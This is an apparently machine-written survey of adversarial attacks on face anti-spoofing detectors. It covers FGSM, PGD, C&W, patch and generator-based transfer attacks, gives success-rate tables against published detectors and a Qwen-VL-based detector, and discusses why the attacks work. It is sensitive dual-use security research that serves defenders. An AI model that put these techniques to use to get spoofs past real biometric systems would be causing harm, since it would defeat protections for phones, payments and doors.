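# Adversarial examples against face anti-spoofing, and how spoof detection can be combined with the detection of adversarial inputs

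## What does face anti-spoofing do, and what is an adversarial example?

Face anti-spoofing determines whether a face image shows a live person in front of the camera or a substitute, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. It is also known as liveness detection or, in international standards, presentation-attack detection. The model that performs it, the spoof detector, protects the face recognition systems that unlock phones, approve payments and open doors. Most spoof detectors are now deep neural networks, and a small, calculated change to an image can flip such a network's output, even when a person would notice nothing. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

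### From the camera to the decision

Face recognition comes in two forms. Verification checks whether two face images show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. Identification looks for one face among many. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe verification as four steps. A detector finds the face, an alignment step moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions, a network reduces the aligned face to a list of numbers, and a matcher compares that list with the one on file. The best systems now exceed 99.8% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark.

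None of those steps checks whether the face belongs to a living person. Engineers design the chain to tolerate changes in lighting, pose and expression, and a decent photograph of the right person falls well within that tolerance. The spoof detector has to make that check. The survey *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to add it to the system. In a serial system, the spoof detector runs first and rejects spoofs before recognition starts. In a parallel system, the detector and the matcher each produce a score, and the system combines the two. In both cases, a spoof's main obstacle is getting a high "real" score, since it already carries the victim's face.

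### Spoofs, and the cues for detecting them

The cheapest spoof is a printed photo, which the attacker holds flat, bends around their face, or cuts open at the eyes and mouth. A replay shows a video of the victim on a phone, tablet or monitor. Three-dimensional masks cost more and look better. Rigid masks are made of paper, resin, plaster or plastic, and flexible ones usually of silicone or latex. Some spoofs cover only part of the face, such as printed glasses or a fake tattoo on the cheek, and Yu and colleagues rate these as harder to detect than spoofs that cover the whole face. Most attackers want to pass as someone else (impersonation), but some only want to hide who they are (obfuscation).

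Each material leaves physical traces. Paper and screens differ from skin in fine texture. A camera pointed at a screen often records moiré, a wavy interference pattern between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's own. Glass, glossy paper and plastic reflect light differently from skin, and prints and screens lack the depth of a face. Early systems also looked for blinking, head movement or the faint colour changes caused by a pulse, but a replayed video can reproduce these.

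Extra sensors help detect spoofs but add cost. A depth camera measures the face's three-dimensional shape directly, which exposes prints and screens but is much less effective against a mask with a nose and cheekbones. Near-infrared cameras detect differences in how skin and other materials reflect light, though image quality falls with distance. Short-wave infrared, at wavelengths around 940 and 1,450 nanometres, detects the water in skin and works against a wider range of spoofs. Many phones and door systems have only an ordinary colour camera, so much of the research uses only colour images.

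### How networks learn the cues

The simplest training method gives every image one label, real or spoof. The network outputs a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for an image $x$, where 1 means real. (Some papers use the opposite convention.) The training loss, binary cross-entropy, is $-\log f(x)$ for a real face and $-\log(1-f(x))$ for a spoof, so a confident wrong answer produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. This method is easy to run, but a single label per image lets the network rely on any feature that happens to separate the two groups. Yu and colleagues give the example of a screen's bezel. A network that has learned to detect bezels will fail when an attacker holds the tablet close enough to the camera that the bezel is out of frame.

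Pixel-wise supervision gives the network more information in training by having it predict a map instead of one number, with a target value for each position. In the binary version, which George and Marcel introduced, the target is all ones for a real face and all zeros for a spoof. This works for a printed photo, but when a live person wears fake glasses, it labels the whole face as a spoof even though most of it is real skin.

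Depth-map supervision trains a network to estimate the relief of a live face from an ordinary colour image, and to output a blank map for a spoof. DepthNet, a compact network of this type, became a common baseline. The blank target suits paper and screens, which are flat, but makes little physical sense for a mask, which has relief.

Detectors trained this way do well on data similar to their training data. On the hardest test of the OULU-NPU dataset, many methods in the survey get average error rates below 5%. When researchers train on one dataset (Replay-Attack) and test on another (CASIA-MFSD), most methods have error rates above 20%, because the cameras and lighting differ. The problem has eased, but Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, still describe weak transfer between datasets as the main limitation of existing detectors.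 They get the best cross-dataset results so far by fine-tuning large general-purpose models. A spoof detector can therefore be unreliable even before anyone attacks it with calculated perturbations.

Five datasets matter for the work on such perturbations. The figures for the first four come from the survey by Yu and colleagues.

- WMCA (2019) has 347 real and 1,332 spoof videos of 72 people, recorded in colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal, with prints, replays, fake glasses and several kinds of mask.
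- CASIA-SURF 3DMask (2020) has 288 real and 864 spoof videos of 48 people, and all its spoofs are 3D-printed masks.
- CelebA-Spoof (2020) is much larger, with 156,384 real and 469,153 spoof still images of 10,177 people, covering prints, replays and paper masks.
- Replay-Mobile (2016) has 390 real and 640 spoof videos of 40 people, with prints and monitor replays.
- GrandFake is the collection that Deb and colleagues assembled for UniFAD, a system that handles physical spoofs and digital attacks on faces together.

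### Two error rates and one threshold

The operator turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold and accepting every face whose score reaches it. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), part 3 of the standard 30107, names the two resulting error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs of one kind that the detector accepts as real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real users that it rejects as spoofs.

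Suppose a detector scores ten real users at 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.43, and ten printed photos at 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24, 0.33, 0.46, 0.55 and 0.71. Moving the threshold then has this effect:

| Threshold | Prints accepted (APCER) | Real users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% |

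Every row uses the same detector. To block every print, an operator has to reject four in ten real users. Only a detector that separates the two groups of scores more widely can improve both columns at once.

APCER is measured for one kind of spoof at a time because an average can hide a kind that always succeeds. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested on ten kinds of spoof. The first catches 90% of all attempts, stopping every spoof of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The second catches 85% of each kind. The first is less secure despite its better average, since an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get in every time. A spoof carrying an adversarial perturbation can easily be a kind that a system always misses. ISO/IEC also warns that any APCER above zero proves only that an attack can succeed, and that a more skilled tester might push the rate higher.

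Its scope stops at the camera. Attacks in which someone feeds images into the system's data path (injection attacks) fall outside it.

### Adversarial examples, formally

Training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ so that the loss on the training images falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for

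$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, although all of them may move at once. If the network classified $x$ correctly and gets $x+\delta$ wrong, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

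In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list two other measures of the size of a change, the number of altered pixels ($L_0$) and the straight-line distance between the images ($L_2$). They concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

For a spoof, the loss is $-\log(1-f(x))$, which is about 0.11 at a score of 0.1 (a correct rejection) and about 2.3 at a score of 0.9. Raising the loss on a spoof therefore pushes its score towards "real". In classification with many categories, researchers distinguish attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer from attacks that accept any wrong answer. A spoof detector has only one wrong answer for each image, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

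Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known shortcut to a solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. FGSM uses only the direction, so it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient up or down by the full budget $\epsilon$. This takes one backward pass through the network. The famous demonstration used a picture of a panda and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The network's label changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to figures reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

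One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings any pixel that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108.

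Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects PGD by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were nearly the same every time. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better solutions, and PGD became the usual test of a defence.

Four other attacks recur in the work on spoof detectors:

- The C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong answer, by minimising the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for as long as the answer stays correct.
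- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also looks for a minimal change: it replaces the network by a straight-line approximation, moves to the nearest point where that approximation changes sides, and repeats until the real decision flips.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other types, with no settings left for the tester to choose badly.
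- A patch attack confines the change to one region but lets the pixels there change drastically; *Adversarial Patch* (2017) showed that a printed patch of this sort can work in the real world on scenes its maker has never seen.

The choice of attack can determine whether a defence looks good, so a good result against a single attack is weak evidence. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images. Croce and Hein ran their ensemble of attacks on more than 50 published models. With a version that needed slightly more computation, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all cases but one.

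### What the attacker knows and can touch

All these formulas except the black-box part of AutoAttack need the network's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has them, along with the architecture and the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the output, but can train a substitute model and create adversarial examples against it, which often fool the target too. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, the semi-white-box attack, in which the attacker needs the target only while training a generator of perturbations.

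Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial product. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue in *AdvFAS* for testing spoof detectors in the white-box setting, because it shows the worst case and because an attacker may be an insider. That seems right for judging a defence, but a white-box success rate does not estimate how often a real attacker would get in.

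Attacks also differ in how the altered image reaches the detector. In a digital attack, the detector receives the exact pixel values the attacker calculated, which in practice requires access to the data path. In a physical attack, the perturbation is printed or shown on a screen and then captured by a camera, subject to the lighting and angle of the scene. A change of a few brightness steps per pixel may be lost in this process. Patches are more likely to work because their changes are large and a person can wear them.

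### Fooling the spoof detector and fooling the matcher

A perturbation could also make a real face score as a spoof. Chen and colleagues leave this case out because they consider it little threat to face recognition. That reasoning holds for an impostor, who would only be rejected, though ISO/IEC mentions that someone forced to unlock a device might want to be rejected. The attack that lets an intruder in makes a spoof pass as real.

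That intruder has to get past two networks, the face matcher and the spoof detector. The print or mask supplies the victim's identity, and the perturbation makes the spoof detector score it as "real", ideally without disturbing the match. Perturbations against face recognition instead change the matcher's result, so that the face matches a different person or no longer matches its owner. The attacker computes them from the matcher's gradients, and that calculation does nothing to raise the spoof detector's score.

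Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds on physical objects. Volunteers wore 3D masks and patches computed against ArcFace, a face recognition network. A DepthNet spoof detector with ordinary training classified 93.21% of the images correctly. The team also printed glasses computed against a spoof detector called CMFL, put them on a 3D mask and filmed it. DepthNet's accuracy was 20.37% on those images, compared with 85.96% on unperturbed ones. The team reported no test of the same mask with plain glasses, so the mask may account for part of that drop. The 93.21% result is easier to interpret, because a mask designed to fool face recognition is still a mask, and the spoof detector usually caught it.

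## How often do perturbed spoofs pass as real faces?

An attacker who knows a detector's internals can get most, and often nearly all, perturbed spoofs past it. In the most detailed test of attackers without that knowledge, success rates ranged from 0% to more than 80%, depending on the attack and the target network. Both findings concern older types of detector, and there is little direct evidence about detectors built on large pretrained models.

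### White-box attacks on three published detectors

Chen and colleagues attacked three published detectors, using the trained parameters that the original developers had shared. HRFP had won a competition on detecting realistic 3D masks. CMFL combines a colour image with a depth map. DBMnet relies on meta-learning, a way of training that rehearses the move to unfamiliar data. The team computed perturbations separately for each detector, and these percentages of attacks succeeded:

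| Attack | HRFP, WMCA | HRFP, 3DMask | CMFL, WMCA | CMFL, 3DMask | DBMnet, WMCA | DBMnet, 3DMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 90.10 | 71.80 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 87.40 | 80.00 | 97.55 | 99.82 | 100.0 | 99.65 |
| Patch | 81.21 | 73.60 | 86.86 | 98.10 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 90.00 | 74.20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 97.00 | 88.40 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.78 | 99.78 |

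An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the highest number in each column matters most. For CMFL and DBMnet, that number is 100% on both datasets. CMFL's depth map gave it little protection, perhaps because an attacker who alters images digitally can alter the depth values too.

The team doesn't report the perturbation budget or the number of images for this test. It also doesn't report how many spoofs each detector accepted before perturbation, so some of these successes could be ordinary errors. A second set of tests measured accuracy before and after perturbation, and the drops were too large for ordinary errors to explain. The team trained several detectors on unperturbed WMCA images and then attacked them with PGD. FAS-wrapper judged 92.31% of unperturbed images correctly but only 2.36% of perturbed spoofs. PatchNet fell from 91.64% to 4.54%, and CMFL from 86.57% to 2.11%.

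Tests that use only standard attacks may underestimate the problem. *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models* describes an add-on that uses the distribution of the image data to find better gradient directions. It raised attack success by nearly 40% on average.

### Does splitting the face into parts help?

HRFP had the lowest numbers in the table. It cuts the face into parts and passes each part through its own convolutional network, while many detectors pass the whole face through a single network. A perturbation against HRFP has to mislead several networks at once, which could plausibly make an attack harder.

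The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The three detectors differ in much more than how they divide the face, and the team did not test a whole-face version of HRFP under the same attacks.

Some of the attacks may also have been too weak. In their standard form, C&W and DeepFool don't limit how much they can change an image. Without a limit, an attacker could turn any spoof into a picture of a live person, so a thorough search should succeed almost every time. C&W succeeded on only 71.80% of the 3DMask attacks against HRFP, so either the search stopped too early or the testers capped the change without reporting it. AutoAttack reached 88.40% on the same dataset, so much of HRFP's apparent resistance to C&W came from the choice of attack.

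Blocking the remaining attempts would give an operator little protection. If each attempt had an independent 88.4% chance of success, an attacker would fail twice in a row only about 1.3% of the time.

In *Learning deep forest for face anti-spoofing*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the neural network with a deep forest, which stacks layers of decision trees. They also converted each image into local binary patterns, which record whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than it. Adversarial examples raised the forest's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER match, by less than 3%. Convolutional networks and vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) did worse. But decision trees have no gradient for an attacker to follow, so the comparison may partly reflect how well the attack suited each model.

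### Attacks without access to the model

An attack can search by trial and error instead of using gradients. *Unraveling robustness of deep face anti-spoofing models against pixel attacks* (Bousnina, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used differential evolution to attack convolutional networks adapted from other image tasks, on four anti-spoofing datasets. In such a pixel attack, the algorithm starts with a population of candidates, each a short list of pixels and their new colours. It creates a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. If the new candidate moves the detector's score closer to "real", it replaces an older one, and the cycle repeats.

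This search needs no knowledge of the network's parameters, but it needs a score for every candidate and many tries. An attacker can get neither from a phone that only unlocks or stays locked and that blocks the user after a few failures.

An attacker can avoid those queries by preparing the perturbation on a different model. *FLDATN* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator network for this purpose. The generator compresses a face image, then expands it back to full size with a perturbation added. During training, one loss keeps the output similar to the original image, while a second pushes the features that a known spoof detector extracts from the altered spoof away from those it extracts from the original. The trained generator takes 0.018 seconds per image, compared with 4.9 seconds for PGD.

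The known detector was CDCN++, which had placed first in one track of a 2020 competition and second in another. The team changed CDCN++ to output a real-or-spoof decision instead of a depth map. The targets were seven other networks, pretrained on general images and then trained on the OULU-NPU dataset. On unperturbed images, their error rates for accepting spoofs and for rejecting real faces were at most 0.16%.

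Peng and colleagues then made 400 adversarial images of 20 faces, showed them on a laptop-sized screen and photographed the screen with a phone. The attack therefore had to survive a camera as well as a change of network. The table gives the percentage that passed as real, for PGD and for one version of the generator, with both attacks computed against CDCN++:

| Network under attack | PGD | FLDATN |
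|---|---|---|
| CDCN++ (known to the attacker) | 75.74 | 53.30 |
| DenseNet-161 | 1.05 | 72.93 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.13 | 50.97 |
| Vision transformer with ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 8.63 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.80 | 3.78 |
| VGG-19 | 0.00 | 3.60 |
| MobileNetV3 | 6.73 | 1.36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.77 | 0.62 |

PGD worked well on the network it was computed for but on almost no others. The generator did much better on two unseen networks, but its success varied widely. The same images fooled DenseNet-161 in 73% of cases and the smaller DenseNet-121 in fewer than 1%.

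The results differed again when the team computed the attacks against DenseNet-161. PGD then succeeded 82.71% of the time on DenseNet-121, while no version of the generator exceeded 0.67%. Across all networks other than the one used to compute the attack, the generator's success rate ranged from 0.04% to 26.89%. An attacker who could not test a perturbation in advance could not rely on any of these rates.

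The experiment also gave the attacker an advantage, because the generator and its targets were trained on the same dataset. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely know what data the vendor had used. In Kilany and Mahfouz's terms, the attack on CDCN++ is semi-white-box, because the generator was trained against that network, and only the other seven results are black-box.

The perturbations were also large. The team aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, a standard measure of distortion. That corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels out of 255. A person would probably notice perturbations of this size, but no one is there to see them when a phone or door is unattended.

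The distortion can still make the attack fail at the other stages of face recognition. For the generator version in the table, the system found a face in 94.24% of the images and matched it to the right person in 79.52%. Multiplying these by the 53.30% that passed CDCN++ gives a success rate of 39.94% against the whole system. The same calculation would reduce the 73% on DenseNet-161 to about 55%.

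*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models* presents a black-box attack that targets the matcher and the spoof detector at the same time.

### Detectors built on foundation models

Many of the newest spoof detectors start from a foundation model, a large network trained on general data that developers adapt to a particular task. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without human labels. Multimodal language models give text answers to written questions about an image.

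A rare perturbation test of such a detector comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-MFAD*. They fine-tuned Qwen-VL, a multimodal language model, in two ways. One version learned from a large set of images with short answers. The other learned from a few thousand examples of step-by-step reasoning, in which the model describes what it sees, attributes it to a cause and then gives a verdict. The attack was white-box and resembled PGD, with the aim of making an answer such as "real" more probable. Accuracy changed as follows:

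| Version | CelebA-Spoof, before and after | Deepfakes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 99.00% → 88.45% | 99.87% → 79.25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.50% → 91.09% | 82.25% → about 75% |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the detector more robust, because its accuracy falls by less under attack. But the reasoning version is also less accurate to begin with. On CelebA-Spoof, it is 6.5 points less accurate than the short-answer version without an attack and 2.6 points more accurate under one. On deepfakes (digitally manipulated faces), the short-answer version is more accurate even under attack.

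A more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. The team raised the perturbation budget in stages to 1.0, which lets every pixel take any value. The attacker could then replace a deepfake with a photo of a live person, yet the reasoning version's accuracy stayed at about 75%. The attack evidently failed to find successful perturbations that must exist. This may be because the verdict comes after a long passage of generated text, and a gradient computed for a single answer word may be a poor guide to changing the whole passage. The introduction to *MS-MFAD* also mentions AutoAttack and a drop of only 3.2%, but neither appears in the detailed results.

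Accuracy may also understate how many fakes passed as real. Pushing an image towards "real" does not lower accuracy on real faces, so if half the test images were real, a detector that accepted every perturbed fake could still be 50% accurate. On MFFI, a deepfake dataset that the models had not trained on, accuracy under attack fell to about 50%.

These results therefore do not show that foundation models solve the problem, and there is reason to expect that they don't, since *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes CLIP itself as vulnerable to small perturbations. Researchers who work on protecting CLIP already have thorough tests that could also be run on a spoof detector built on CLIP. For example, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses PGD with 10 and with 100 steps, C&W and AutoAttack, with PGD budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 in its main tests.

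Using a public model may also help the attacker. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) kept 24 pretrained image encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of each, with at most about 3,000 adjustable weights. Anyone can download encoders like these, so an attacker who guessed which one a product used would know everything about the detector except its final layer.

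### Unseen spoofs and calculated perturbations

Published benchmarks for these detectors mostly measure generalisation, meaning how well a detector copes with new cameras, new people and new kinds of spoof. For a threshold $\tau$, the share of new spoofs it accepts is

$$E_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ge \tau]\big]$$

where $Q$ is the new collection of spoofs and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The corresponding share under attack is

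$$E_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ge \tau]\Big]$$

The first formula averages over spoofs made without using the detector, while the second takes the worst case among the permitted perturbations of each spoof. Suppose one in a million permitted perturbations makes a certain printed photo pass as real. Random variation in lighting or paper would almost never produce that perturbation, so the detector would test very well on new photos, but an attacker with access to its gradient might find the perturbation in a few dozen steps.

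Since $\delta = 0$ is always permitted, $E_{\text{adv}}$ can never be smaller than $E_{\text{new}}$ on the same spoofs. A detector that does poorly on new spoofs will therefore also do poorly under attack, but one that does well on them may still fail under attack. DBMnet, for example, was trained to handle unfamiliar data, yet every type of attack succeeded against it at least 99.65% of the time.

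Recent benchmarks cover the first quantity well. In tests by Lorenz and colleagues, InternViT-6B was the encoder with the lowest average error within a single dataset. Its error rate was 4.4% when they trained and tested it on MSU-MFSD, and between 14.7% and 45.3% on three other datasets. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also compared 16 multimodal language models and 30 image encoders by their error rates within and across datasets.

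Other benchmarks include more kinds of attack. The UniAttackData+ dataset, from *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025), contains 697,347 videos with 14 types of physical attack and 40 types of digital attack. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) tests a CLIP-based detector on 5,383 samples from this dataset.

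Some benchmarks include an "adversarial" category. *UniShield* (2026) builds on an earlier dataset, UniAttackData, and treats adversarial images as one of six attack types, alongside prints, replays and face swaps. These images are a fixed set used to test every detector, so a detector can learn to recognise them and still accept a spoof that an attacker has perturbed using that detector's own gradients.

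## Why does a small perturbation change the decision?

A spoof detector adds up evidence from tens of thousands of pixel values, so an attacker who changes each one slightly in the right direction can change the total a lot. It is harder to explain why a trained network responds to such faint patterns. The leading explanation is that faint patterns help to tell the classes apart, and spoof detection may depend on them more than most tasks do. Experiments on spoof detectors fit this explanation but do not prove it.

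### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The total is $z = w^\top x + b$, and the probability of "real" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. To raise $z$ as far as the budget $\epsilon$ allows, an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The total then grows by

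$$\Delta z = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight.

For example, a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 inputs, three for each pixel. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, each input shifts the total by about 0.00003 on average. Together, the inputs shift it by about 0.0314 × 0.001 × 49,152, or 1.54. Suppose the model gives a printed photo a 0.27 probability of being real, which corresponds to a total of about −0.99. The perturbation raises the total to 0.55 and the probability to 0.63, so the print passes at a threshold of 0.5.

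Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight in the example has a size of exactly 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is $\epsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.007, and the probability stays at 0.27. A detector can therefore tolerate sensor noise and still fail against a calculated perturbation that is no larger. Training on random noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, and it misclassified 86.2% of images perturbed with FGSM, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

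For linear models, this explanation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on perturbed ones. The perturbation was large, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but a person could still read the digits.

The linear explanation is a hypothesis for deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual building blocks behave almost linearly, because designers choose them to be easy to train. They also pointed out that FGSM works even though it treats a network as linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of near-linearity directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper presents a way to calculate exactly where a network passes from one piece to the next along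 a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed more joins than a line in a random direction, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption.

That conclusion holds against the strict version of the linear account, in which a single linear function covers both the original and the perturbed image. Many small effects could still add up across several linear pieces, and it isn't surprising that a direction chosen to change the output a lot crosses more boundaries between pieces than a random one. The bigger gap in the linear account is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person would notice.

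### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer: the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function $g(x)$ that turns an image into a number. If $y$ is +1 for a real face and −1 for a spoof, the feature is useful when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, g(x)\big] > 0$$

so that it tends to be positive for real faces and negative for spoofs. To see whether it is also robust, let an attacker choose the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

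$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big]$$

If this average is still positive, the feature is robust. If the first average is positive but the second is negative, the feature is useful but non-robust. Suppose a measure of skin texture averages +0.5 for real faces and −0.5 for spoofs, and a perturbation within the budget can shift it by 0.8 in either direction. Its first average is 0.5 and its second is −0.3, so under attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so the network will learn this one.

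The main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of one class, say a dog, perturbed it slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing each new class at random, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes of small photos, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images.

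A harder version of the experiment always replaced a given class with the same wrong class, so the visible content of the training images was misleading. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary images. It must have learned from the perturbations, so they carry information that helps to classify ordinary images.

This could also explain why a perturbation computed for one network sometimes fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations.

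Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. They cite perturbations by Nakkiran that fool one network but don't help a new one learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A retrained network might not have those blind spots, but it would probably learn the same non-robust features again.

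Researchers also disagree about what the features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general-purpose representations.

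### Why spoof detection may be more exposed

A network that tells dogs from cats can use the shape of the ears or muzzle, which a change of a few brightness levels can't alter much. A spoof detector has fewer shape cues to use. Live and spoof images both show a human face, often the same person's, and a good print or replay preserves the outline, features and expression. The images differ mostly in fine texture, reflections, slight colour shifts and moiré.

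Some of these cues are weak enough for a small perturbation to remove them entirely. For example, if a screen leaves moiré stripes that alternately lighten and darken the skin by 5 brightness levels, a perturbation limited to 8 levels could cancel them. Within the same limit, a perturbation could add a little skin-like grain to a print that is too smooth.

A small perturbation can't erase larger traces, such as a paper edge or a tablet's bezel, but an attacker can often keep those out of the frame. The detector then has to rely on smaller traces, which are the hardest to remove by hand, but a computed perturbation may erase them more easily than any others.

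This argument is plausible but unproven. Ilyas and colleagues ran their relabelling experiment on photos of everyday objects and animals, where the robust features are much stronger than in spoof detection. The closest evidence from spoof detection comes from experiments that deliberately changed texture and measured whether attacks improved.

### Adding texture to the attack

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, built a spoof detector with several outputs so that they could attack each one separately. A shared network, the backbone, processes the image and feeds six branches. One gives the real-or-spoof decision. Three others predict facial attributes (such as glasses), the type of spoof and the illumination. The last two produce 14 × 14 maps, one of depth and one of reflections. The depth branch trains on the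 usual targets, with a blank map for a spoof, while the reflection branch trains on a map of the reflected light for a spoof and a blank map for a live person.

The team's second component, semantic feature augmentation, produces a "live" map and a "spoof" map for each image. These maps highlight what the detector associates with each class. Two generator networks, $G_{live}$ and $G_{spoof}$, supply the raw material, and a texture filter based on local binary patterns determines how much of each goes into each region:

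$$M_{live} = \text{lbp}(x) \odot G_{live}(x) - \big[1-\text{lbp}(x)\big] \odot G_{spoof}(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The formula for the spoof map is the same with every sign reversed, so adding one map is the same as subtracting the other. The detector's parameters stay fixed while the generators learn to produce a live map that makes the detector accept a spoof when the map is added to the image, and a spoof map that makes it reject a real face. The training loss rewards only the wrong decision and has no term that keeps the maps faint.

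In the attack itself, the team adds a map to the image, computes the gradient at that point, and then takes the usual FGSM step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x+SFA(x)} L\big)$$

where $SFA(x)$ is the map for the image's correct class. The idea is that a gradient computed on an image with exaggerated live or spoof features will point more directly at the difference between them.

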